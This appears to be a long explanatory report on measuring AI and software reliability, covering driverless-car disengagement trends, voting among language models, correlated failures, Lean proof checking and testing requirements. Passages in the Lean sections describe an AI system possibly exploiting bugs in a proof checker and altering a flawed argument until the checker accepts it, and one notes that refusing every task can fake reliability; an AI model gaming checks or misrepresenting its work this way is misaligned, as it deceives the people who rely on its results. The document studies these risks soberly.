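Min and colleagues studied the 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported in the two years from December 2017. They fitted three standard growth models: Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull. They also fitted a spline, a curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, which could follow almost any pattern as long as the total number of disengagements never decreased. If a standard model missed a real pattern, the spline should fit clearly better.

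They compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit but penalises extra adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better, but a difference of less than about 2 is little evidence that one curve is better than another.

| Company | Best standard model | AIC of that model | AIC of the spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Gompertz | 2,769.7 | 2,756.2 |
| Cruise | Gompertz | 2,047.4 | 2,046.1 |
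| Pony AI | Weibull | 498.7 | 479.7 |
| Zoox | Musa-Okumoto | 687.7 | 688.8 |

For Cruise and Zoox, the best standard model did about as well as the spline. For Waymo, the spline did better because it followed rises and falls in the rate that the standard curves smoothed over, though those curves stayed within the spline's 95 per cent confidence band.

None of the standard models matched Pony AI's record. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, so the fitted disengagement rate began near 10 per thousand miles. It ended near 0.1, but much of this apparent hundredfold improvement depends on those two cars.

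The best-fitting standard curves had falling disengagement rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI, and Min and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved overall. For Zoox, the best fit was a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles.

This comparison could not test whether the failure rate falls but levels off above zero. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, a car driving at a steady pace has only a finite number of disengagements, so the rate must eventually approach zero whatever the data. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate either approaches zero or never falls. The comparison did not include Bastani and Chen's combination of a falling rate and a fixed one.

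### Allowing for extra variation

In 2026 Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model, in which a company's rate per mile changes by the same factor every month:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × e^(α + βt)

The monthly multiplier is e^β. A value of 0.95 means the rate falls by 5 per cent each month, and a value of 1 means no trend.

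The usual way to calculate the uncertainty in β assumes that disengagements follow a Poisson process, in which the variance of a monthly count equals its expected value. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. If the expected value is nine, the variance should also be nine, so the count should typically differ from nine by about three.

Real counts can vary more than this, for example because a bad software release causes a cluster of failures. A few bad months near the start of the record can then look like the beginning of a steady improvement. Pan and colleagues measured the extra variation with

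φ = Σ((observed − expected)² / expected) / (number of months − number of fitted parameters)

If the Poisson assumption holds, φ is close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what the assumption implies. Multiplying the standard error of β by √φ to correct for this raised Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016.

| Company | Disengagements per thousand miles | Monthly multiplier | φ | 95% range after correction |
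|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 0.979 | 2.03 | 0.95 to 1.01 |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 0.930 | 1.09 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 0.864 | 2.99 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 1.008 | 1.12 | 0.96 to 1.05 |

Disengagement rates at Cruise and Pony AI fell by the equivalent of 58 and 83 per cent a year, respectively. Pony AI's trend still depends partly on two cars that had many early disengagements.

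Waymo's trend was borderline before the correction, with a range of about 0.96 to 1.00. After the correction, the data were consistent with anything from a 47 per cent fall in Waymo's rate over a year to a 13 per cent rise. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to monitor the rate instead of reporting progress. Their result is compatible with the falling curve that Min and colleagues found, because the best-fitting curve can fall even when the data are too variable to rule out no change.

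The correction widens the ranges but does not explain the extra variation. Changes in the fleet or in the routes the cars drove could have caused it.

### Why fewer disengagements may not mean a better car

A car's disengagement rate can fall just because it drives easier routes. Suppose a car disengages 0.5 times per thousand miles in a city centre and 0.05 times elsewhere. If the share of its driving in the city centre falls from 50 to 15 per cent over a year, its overall rate falls from 0.275 to about 0.118. This 57 per cent reduction is nearly the same as Cruise's, but involves no change in the software. The California records do not include the type of road, so nobody can adjust for it.

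Harder test conditions can also hide real improvement. Merkel expected companies to begin on easy roads and gradually add heavier traffic and worse weather. Waymo was also moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where companies did not have to report disengagements, and it found and fixed problems in simulation. Its California miles therefore measure only part of the testing its software had received.

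The disengagement rate is not a measure of safety, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). A cautious driver may take over when the car would have managed safely, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers may trust a better car more and watch it less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss problems.

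Merkel cites work by Favarò and colleagues, who found that the accident rate of Waymo's cars stayed roughly constant through 2017, while disengagements became much rarer. The constant accident rate does not prove that the cars failed to improve, because safety drivers prevented some accidents and other road users caused many of the rest. Merkel also warns that if regulators required a low disengagement rate, companies might tell their drivers not to take over in marginal situations.

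### Detecting a residual failure rate

A small residual failure rate would be hard to detect even if testers counted every failure and the roads never changed. For the earlier program with 100 expected faults, the Goel-Okumoto curve gives 100 × (e^(−5) − e^(−7)), or about 0.58, expected failures between hours 500 and 700 of testing. Intrinsic errors at a constant rate of 0.005 per hour would add one expected failure, for a total of 1.58.

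These totals are too small to tell apart reliably. The chance of seeing no failures at all is 56 per cent without intrinsic errors and 21 per cent with them. Suppose a team concludes that there is a residual rate only if it sees at least three failures in those 200 hours. It will wrongly reach that conclusion about 2 per cent of the time when there is no such rate, but will detect a real one only 21 per cent of the time.

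Longer testing helps. If the team continues until hour 1,700 and uses the same rule, it will detect the residual rate 96 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent. But this calculation assumes the team knows exactly how quickly the ordinary faults disappear.

It also assumes that the program has no additional faults that cause failures much less often. Suppose instead that the program has no intrinsic errors but has 100 such faults, each causing one failure every 20,000 hours. Between hours 500 and 1,700, these faults would cause about 5.7 failures, compared with six from the intrinsic errors. Testers could not use the failure count to distinguish these explanations until many thousands of hours had passed and they had found a large share of the rare faults.

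For the same reason, two years of driving data cannot establish whether the rate has a permanent lower limit. Cruise's fitted rate was about 0.05 per thousand miles by the end, and it could then have levelled off just below that or kept falling towards zero. Zoox's constant rate does not establish a limit either, because its record is consistent with anything from a 36 per cent fall to an 89 per cent rise over a year.

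Knowing what caused each failure could help. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) separates by cause the disengagements that Waymo reported for its test cars between 2019 and 2022. The rate due to software discrepancies rose, then fell clearly after about six months. The rate due to perception discrepancies, where a component such as a camera or radar fails to detect objects accurately, did not improve. It stayed at about one every four years after a car's first 100 days.

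This resembles Bastani and Chen's combination of a falling process and a constant one, but the method could have hidden improvements in perception. Jäger and colleagues measured time from when each car entered service, and the cars entered service over more than three years, so two cars of the same age could have been running very different software. They did not know which software version each car was running. No car that entered service between February and November 2022 had a perception disengagement, although these cars also had less time to drive. The standard growth model they used also fitted the software failures poorly.

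### Classifiers, language models and agents

Experimenters have more control over an image classifier than over cars on public roads. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Faddi and colleagues (2025), who trained a neural network to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes until it reached a chosen accuracy, such as 70 per cent. They then altered other pictures to try to make the network misclassify them, and counted each misclassification as a failure. After every round, they retrained the network on data that included the altered pictures, then attacked it again.

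Their growth model takes the conditions of each round into account. It is equivalent to

m(t) = ω × (1 − (1 − h₁)^g₁ × (1 − h₂)^g₂ × … × (1 − hₜ)^gₜ)

Here ω is the number of failures that unlimited testing would find, and h₁ is the baseline chance that round 1 reveals any particular one of them. The exponent g₁ adjusts that chance for conditions such as attack strength. For example, an exponent of 2 raises a baseline chance of 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

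Faddi and colleagues fitted the model to 90 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest. Including the conditions helped the curves follow the failure count. The network's accuracy fell under attack and recovered with retraining. But if there were 30 rounds, the remaining data would cover only three, which is a small test for a model chosen from several.

The formula assumes a finite total, ω, but an attacker can keep producing new pictures. The failure rate under deliberate attack may also differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use.

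One error in an AI system can also cause others, whereas Poisson models assume that failures are independent. Zheng and colleagues describe a simulation by Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) of a driverless car with two modules that detect objects and a third that combines their results to locate them. Pan's team introduced errors into the first two modules in different kinds of weather. A model in which an error in one module raises the error rate of another made better predictions than Poisson models did. Because the team introduced the errors themselves, the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they arise.

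Pan and colleagues (2026) propose using the same growth models for agents, with events such as unsafe tool calls in place of disengagements. They do not fit one because suitable records of agent use are still missing.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) measures how long a language model stays consistent in a conversation with someone trying to make it contradict itself. Abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk of a contradiction. A reliability growth model would instead need failure rates from successive versions of the same system, under comparable conditions.

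## Can a system be reliable when its model keeps making errors?

A system's failure rate can be higher than its model's error rate, for example on long tasks where one wrong step can ruin the result. It can also be lower if the system compares several answers or tests each answer before using it. Pan and colleagues stress that a deployed AI system consists of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight as well as a model.

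### Voting

Suppose a system asks a model the same yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong when two or three answers are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three copies of a model each get 10 per cent of tasks wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. But voting doesn't help with tasks that every copy gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5 per cent of all tasks, while each copy's overall error rate is still 10 per cent. Each copy is then wrong on about 5.3 per cent of the other tasks. If those errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.8 per cent of the other tasks, and its overall error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent.

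| Number of votes | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, if 5% of tasks defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.02% |

More votes cannot bring the figures in the last column below 5 per cent. In Google's test of easy questions, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so voting among its own answers would have removed very few of them.

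### How often models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. The agents did 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always used the model Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, for 6,000 tasks each.

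| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used Mistral Small, they both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using different models weakened the link between their failures, but it remained strong. Using models from different companies made no consistent further difference.

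The second agent worked from the first one's output, so one failure could have caused the other. A smaller experiment avoided this by giving the same task to three agents separately. Two agents that used the same model still both failed on about 83 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Since the two failed about equally often, each was right on only about 9 per cent of the tasks the other got wrong.

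These models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks. The 160-token limit on each answer may also have made some tasks hard for every model. The overlap could be smaller for stronger models or easier tasks.

When the models differ, a majority of weaker ones can also outvote the best one. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one warning, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs, so it was much better than the weakest model but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether voting or GPT-5-mini alone is more reliable in general.

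The code that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and the majority is wrong with probability M, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)M

Adding more models cannot bring this below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a vote counter failing on 5 per cent of demands would erase most of the advantage over the middle model.

### A million steps without an error

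Voting works much better when errors rarely coincide. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would make about 1,000 mistakes.

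The researchers split the task so that each call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replied with its move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt. The prompts therefore never included a long history, which can make a model worse at steps it usually gets right.

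At each step, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins, and the sequence is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

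p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The probability of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1). For the 20-disk puzzle, these formulas give:

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Expected calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10.5 million |

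The required lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a task a million times longer would need a lead of only five votes. But the cost of the model calls rises steeply if each call has to produce many moves, because two votes then match only if their whole sequences are the same.

The system completed the puzzle without an error. The researchers had chosen GPT-4.1 mini because it was projected to cost less than more advanced reasoning models, which made errors about as often on single moves. They discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent of shorter ones.

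The formulas assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In an earlier trial on 10,000 steps, two runs of the model never made an error on the same step. But one step in the full task needed 18 votes. In some answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. If such a mistake is more common than the right move, voting makes the right move less likely to be chosen. When p, the chance that a vote is right, is 40 per cent, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, and one such step could ruin the whole run.

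The puzzle suited this method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A short description contained everything the model needed to choose the next move. Only one move was correct at each step, so ordinary code could compare the votes. The researchers could also calculate the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps and choose the lead before the full run.

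Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out long tasks, and they leave open how many important problems can be divided into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, the model itself decided how to split up multiplications of five-digit numbers, and the system solved all of them when given enough votes.

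### Checking mathematical proofs

Some tasks allow a system to test an answer directly instead of comparing it with other answers. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs so that a program can check them. Lean's checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow. The system can discard every rejected attempt, so a model can fail hundreds of times and still produce a correct proof.

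The checker does not establish that the theorem is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians using Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

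Lean would not accept any proof of that statement, but other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove than intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement would be trivial, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it.

For example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

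About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena reports that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is only weak evidence that checking catches errors, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals. About 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake would more likely than not have occurred among those even if checking made no difference.

A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems released with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main result.

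Similarly, OpenAI later published six papers, dated 4 December 2026, that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which that proof does not cover.

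Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the intended theorem. An expert can check a two-line statement in moments, but one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. An error in any of them could change what the statement means.

The written argument must also be checked separately. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. When an AI system translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can change the argument until the checker accepts it. The accepted proof still establishes the theorem stated in the Lean code but does not show that the written reasoning is sound.

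### When the checker is wrong

Lean's checker is ordinary software and can contain faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a missing check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that an independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because the version used had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

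A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean because part of it was translated from Lean's code. Checkers that share code can fail together, as copies of a model do.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official checker and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the software used to build and run con-leche works correctly. A version of con-leche in another programming language guards against faults in that software.

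In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubted the value of extra checkers, saying he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own checker had accepted. But fooling both checkers in the Collatz case took two separate bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

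A model that makes many attempts to satisfy a checker might find a fault in the checker before it finds a proof. Joachim Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that this concern was still theoretical because he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Breitner developed con-leche, a proof checker that mathematicians used in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

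### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by leaving some tasks to someone else. The diagnostic program described earlier did this by referring some patients to a specialist, so it diagnosed fewer patients itself. A system's coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a warning signal flags 200 tasks, including 80 of the 100 errors. If the system answers only the other 800, it makes 20 errors, so its error rate falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. If the signal flagged 200 tasks at random, it would catch only about 20 of the errors, and the error rate would stay at about 10 per cent.

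Disagreement between votes can serve as the signal. If the system answers only when three votes agree, and each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, it answers 73 per cent of yes-or-no questions and is wrong on 0.14 per cent of those. But if every copy fails on the same 5 per cent of tasks, as in the earlier example, it answers 86 per cent of questions and is wrong on 5.8 per cent of those, which is no better than a simple majority that answers everything. The copies agree on the wrong answer to those tasks, so the system still answers them, and most of the questions it declines are ones the majority would have got right.

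A model's stated confidence is another possible signal, but Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better than older ones at recognizing which GAIA tasks they had failed.

Sending the declined tasks to a person adds that person's errors to the total. If a reviewer is wrong on 5 per cent of the 200 tasks above, those ten errors and the system's 20 give a total failure rate of 3 per cent. The reviewer's error rate may be higher than on ordinary work, because the signal selects hard cases.

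Pan and colleagues count declining a task or asking for human review as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. By that standard, a system that refused every task could appear perfectly reliable, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of tasks the system answers. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published results in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, coverage was about 9 per cent, though some results were only partial solutions.

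### How good the test has to be

Voting, checking and declining all need a test of correctness that is more dependable than the model, at least on the answers the model gets wrong. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, α the share of wrong answers that pass the test, and β the share of right answers that pass. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)α / ((1 − p)α + pβ)

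For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, three possible tests of a yes-or-no answer would give:

| Test | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Right answers accepted (β) | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an independent copy | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Agreement with a copy that shares 91% of its errors | 91% | 99% | 9.3% |
| A checker that seldom accepts a wrong answer | 0.01% | 100% | 0.001% |

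The two copies are equally accurate overall, but only the independent one is much use as a test. The 91 per cent figure is inferred from Bhardwaj and colleagues' smaller experiment, which implies that much overlap between two agents using the same model. However, their model failed far more often than 10 per cent of the time.

Harder tasks require a stricter checker. If a model finds a correct proof only once in 1,000 attempts, about 9 per cent of the proofs that the checker in the last row accepts are wrong. Searching for proofs of difficult theorems is therefore safe only with a checker that almost never accepts a false one.

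Many everyday tasks have no comparable test. Ordinary code can confirm that a meeting summary is under 200 words, but not that it includes the most important decision. A person or another model then has to check the summary, and a second model may miss the same decision.

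## What evidence supports a claim about AI reliability, and when does it expire?

A checker accepts or rejects one answer at a time, but a claim about reliability also covers answers the system has not given yet. Engineers support such a claim with a record of past use or testing, which has to be long enough to justify the claim. The record loses its value if the system changes or people start using the system differently.

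### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on each trial with unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If p were 3/n, that chance would be about e^(−3), or 5 per cent. A higher p would make that chance even smaller, so after n trials without a failure, statisticians treat 3/n as the upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence.

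After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. One failure in n trials raises that limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours at the same confidence level, engineers need about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running simultaneously.

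Some industries do set targets this strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a system installed on 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

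Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that barely met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running ten copies would wait an average of 114,000 years to see one failure.

Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure record of a program from which testers had removed six bugs. On that curve, each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. For a system handling ten inputs per second, the curve reached the target after 23 repairs. Even if the trend held that far beyond the data, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years on average.

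One exception is a system that receives few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to wait only 1.3 years for a failure at the target rate. Few AI systems qualify, because running a large model and judging its answer usually take much longer than a tenth of a second.

Voting among several programs does not avoid the problem either. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. But if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of showing none. Testers could easily conclude that the programs fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

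### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same limit from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. On their definition of having no opinion, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this estimate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the next ten hours, but only an even chance of getting through another 1,000. Claiming an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion first.

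A stronger prior belief would reduce the testing needed, but that belief also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only 1,000, must essentially have believed in the million before testing began. A developer's past success helps less than it might seem. If a development method has met its target on all n previous products, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of success on the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes out of eight.

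Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier article. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence that people require. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and they thought doubts about the test itself, such as whether the program judging the results was right, mattered more than the test's length.

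Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to treating software failures as random trials at all. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020.

The 3/n limit after those hours is about one failure in 11,700 hours. This limit holds for the long-run average, since 29 February comes only once in about 35,000 hours. But using it to forecast the next day, 29 February, would have put the chance of failure at no more than 0.2 per cent, when failure was certain. The example therefore counts against assuming a constant failure rate, but engineers can still estimate an average one.

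Daniels and Tudor also point out that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. If an agent stores notes from earlier sessions, for example, a million tests that each start with an empty memory cannot show how it behaves after a year of accumulating notes.

### What AI adds to the problem

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble future use, which is harder to ensure when users can type anything. Suppose testers run 30,000 conversations, 30 of them in Welsh, and see no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate for the tested mix is one in 10,000. For a customer whose users all write in Welsh, only the 30 Welsh conversations count directly, so the limit is about one in 10.

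Testing also depends on someone recognising the failures. If a checker notices 90 per cent of them and misses the rest at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials rises only from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if the checker never notices one kind of failure, such as a summary that omits the most important decision, no number of clean trials can put a limit on how often that kind occurs.

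The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose a company grades 100,000 conversations a month and finds no failures, but replaces the model every month. After ten years it has 12 million clean conversations, which would support a limit of one failure in four million if they all came from the same model. But only 100,000 came from the current model, and those support a limit of one in 33,000.

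Ordinary software has the same difficulty in principle. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a bad repair could increase the failure rate without limit, and that running a repaired program for a long time seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Programmers can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by showing that a repair affects only one part of the code, but developers who retrain a model can seldom do this.

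A team can check an update by comparing the old and new models on the same inputs. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that the update makes fewer than one right answer in a million wrong, the team needs about three million comparisons in which no right answer becomes wrong. Identical outputs don't need grading, but language models often word the same answer differently, so most of the comparisons may need a judge.

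Retesting a model on failures that developers have already used to train it adds little evidence of reliability. Daniels and Tudor distinguish a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing from one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and then had those ten defects fixed. Neither has a known defect, but the second will probably show more defects.

### A statistical method for language models

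Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, for a stated mix of tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into narrower groups.
2. Count right and wrong answers in each group. Results in one group also adjust the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps most where a group has few tests.
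3. Weight the groups by how often users need them, according to the operational profile.
4. Repeat the calculation for a range of prior beliefs, and report the lowest and highest results in place of a single value.

The last step matters most when data are scarce. Suppose an assistant gets 45 of 50 test tasks right. One assessor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen five successes and five failures, and another starts with the equivalent of nine successes and one failure. After adding the test results, the first assessor estimates the success rate at 50 in 60, or 83 per cent, and the second at 54 in 60, or 90 per cent.

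The two assessors disagree more about a run of tasks. The first puts the chance of ten successes in a row at 18 per cent, and the second puts it at 38 per cent. If the assistant had instead got 4,500 of 5,000 tasks right, both would put it at about 35 per cent.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, using two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. They estimated that each model had roughly an 80 to 87 per cent chance of completing the next task, and that the chance of completing every task in a series fell quickly as the series got longer. These estimates partly conflict with the accuracies they report, most clearly for GPT-4o.

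The weights are proportional to the size of each data set, so coding counts for 15 per cent of the total. With those weights, the reported accuracies imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes about 81 per cent of tasks. For a programmer whose work is 85 per cent coding, the same accuracies imply 54 per cent, and the chance of ten successes in a row falls from 12 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

A simulation compared methods against a known true success rate of 58.6 per cent. With the smaller samples and the correct weights, a simple calculation that treated every group separately was off by 0.8 percentage points. The hierarchical method gave a range of answers that were off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, so it was no more accurate, although its range did show how much the answer depended on prior beliefs.

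The results for the larger samples contain an error. With two of the three sets of weights, the hierarchical method's median estimates lie below the 90 per cent intervals that should contain them, so these results cannot show whether the method improves with more data.

The method also requires each task to start in a new session, so that one result does not affect the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents that carry memory between tasks and say these agents need a different model.

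### The reliability case

An estimate is useful only to someone who knows what it covers. Pan and colleagues recommend recording what it covers in a reliability case, an argument that combines a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and the evidence. They complete one for the driverless cars whose disengagement rates they analysed. The table contains shortened versions of their entries and a made-up case for an assistant that answers billing questions.

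| Element | Driverless cars in California | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Drive on public roads under the state's testing rules | Answer questions about a bill |
| Conditions | Four companies' cars, December 2017 to November 2019 | One company's customers, writing in English, under current prices |
| Failure | The car leaves autonomous mode | A wrong amount, or a promise the company has not authorised |
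| Measure | Disengagements per mile, and their trend | Failures per 1,000 conversations |
| Evidence | Reports that companies must file | A graded random sample of real conversations |
| Monitoring | Monthly rate, adjusted for miles driven | Weekly graded sample |
| Limits and reasons to retest | Ignores differences between cars; collisions need separate analysis | New model, instructions, tools or price list |

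Changing only the definition of failure can change a system's measured reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on programming problems rose from 47 to 49 per cent when Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allowed it three attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt worked. An assessor needs to know whether users will get one attempt or three, and whether they can tell which attempt worked.

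Pan and colleagues want the case to cover severity as well as frequency. They measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose an agent makes a $10 mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a $10 million mistake once in a million. On average, the small mistakes cost one cent per task and the large ones cost $10 per task. A test of 10,000 tasks would reveal about ten of the small mistakes but probably none of the large ones, which account for nearly all the risk.

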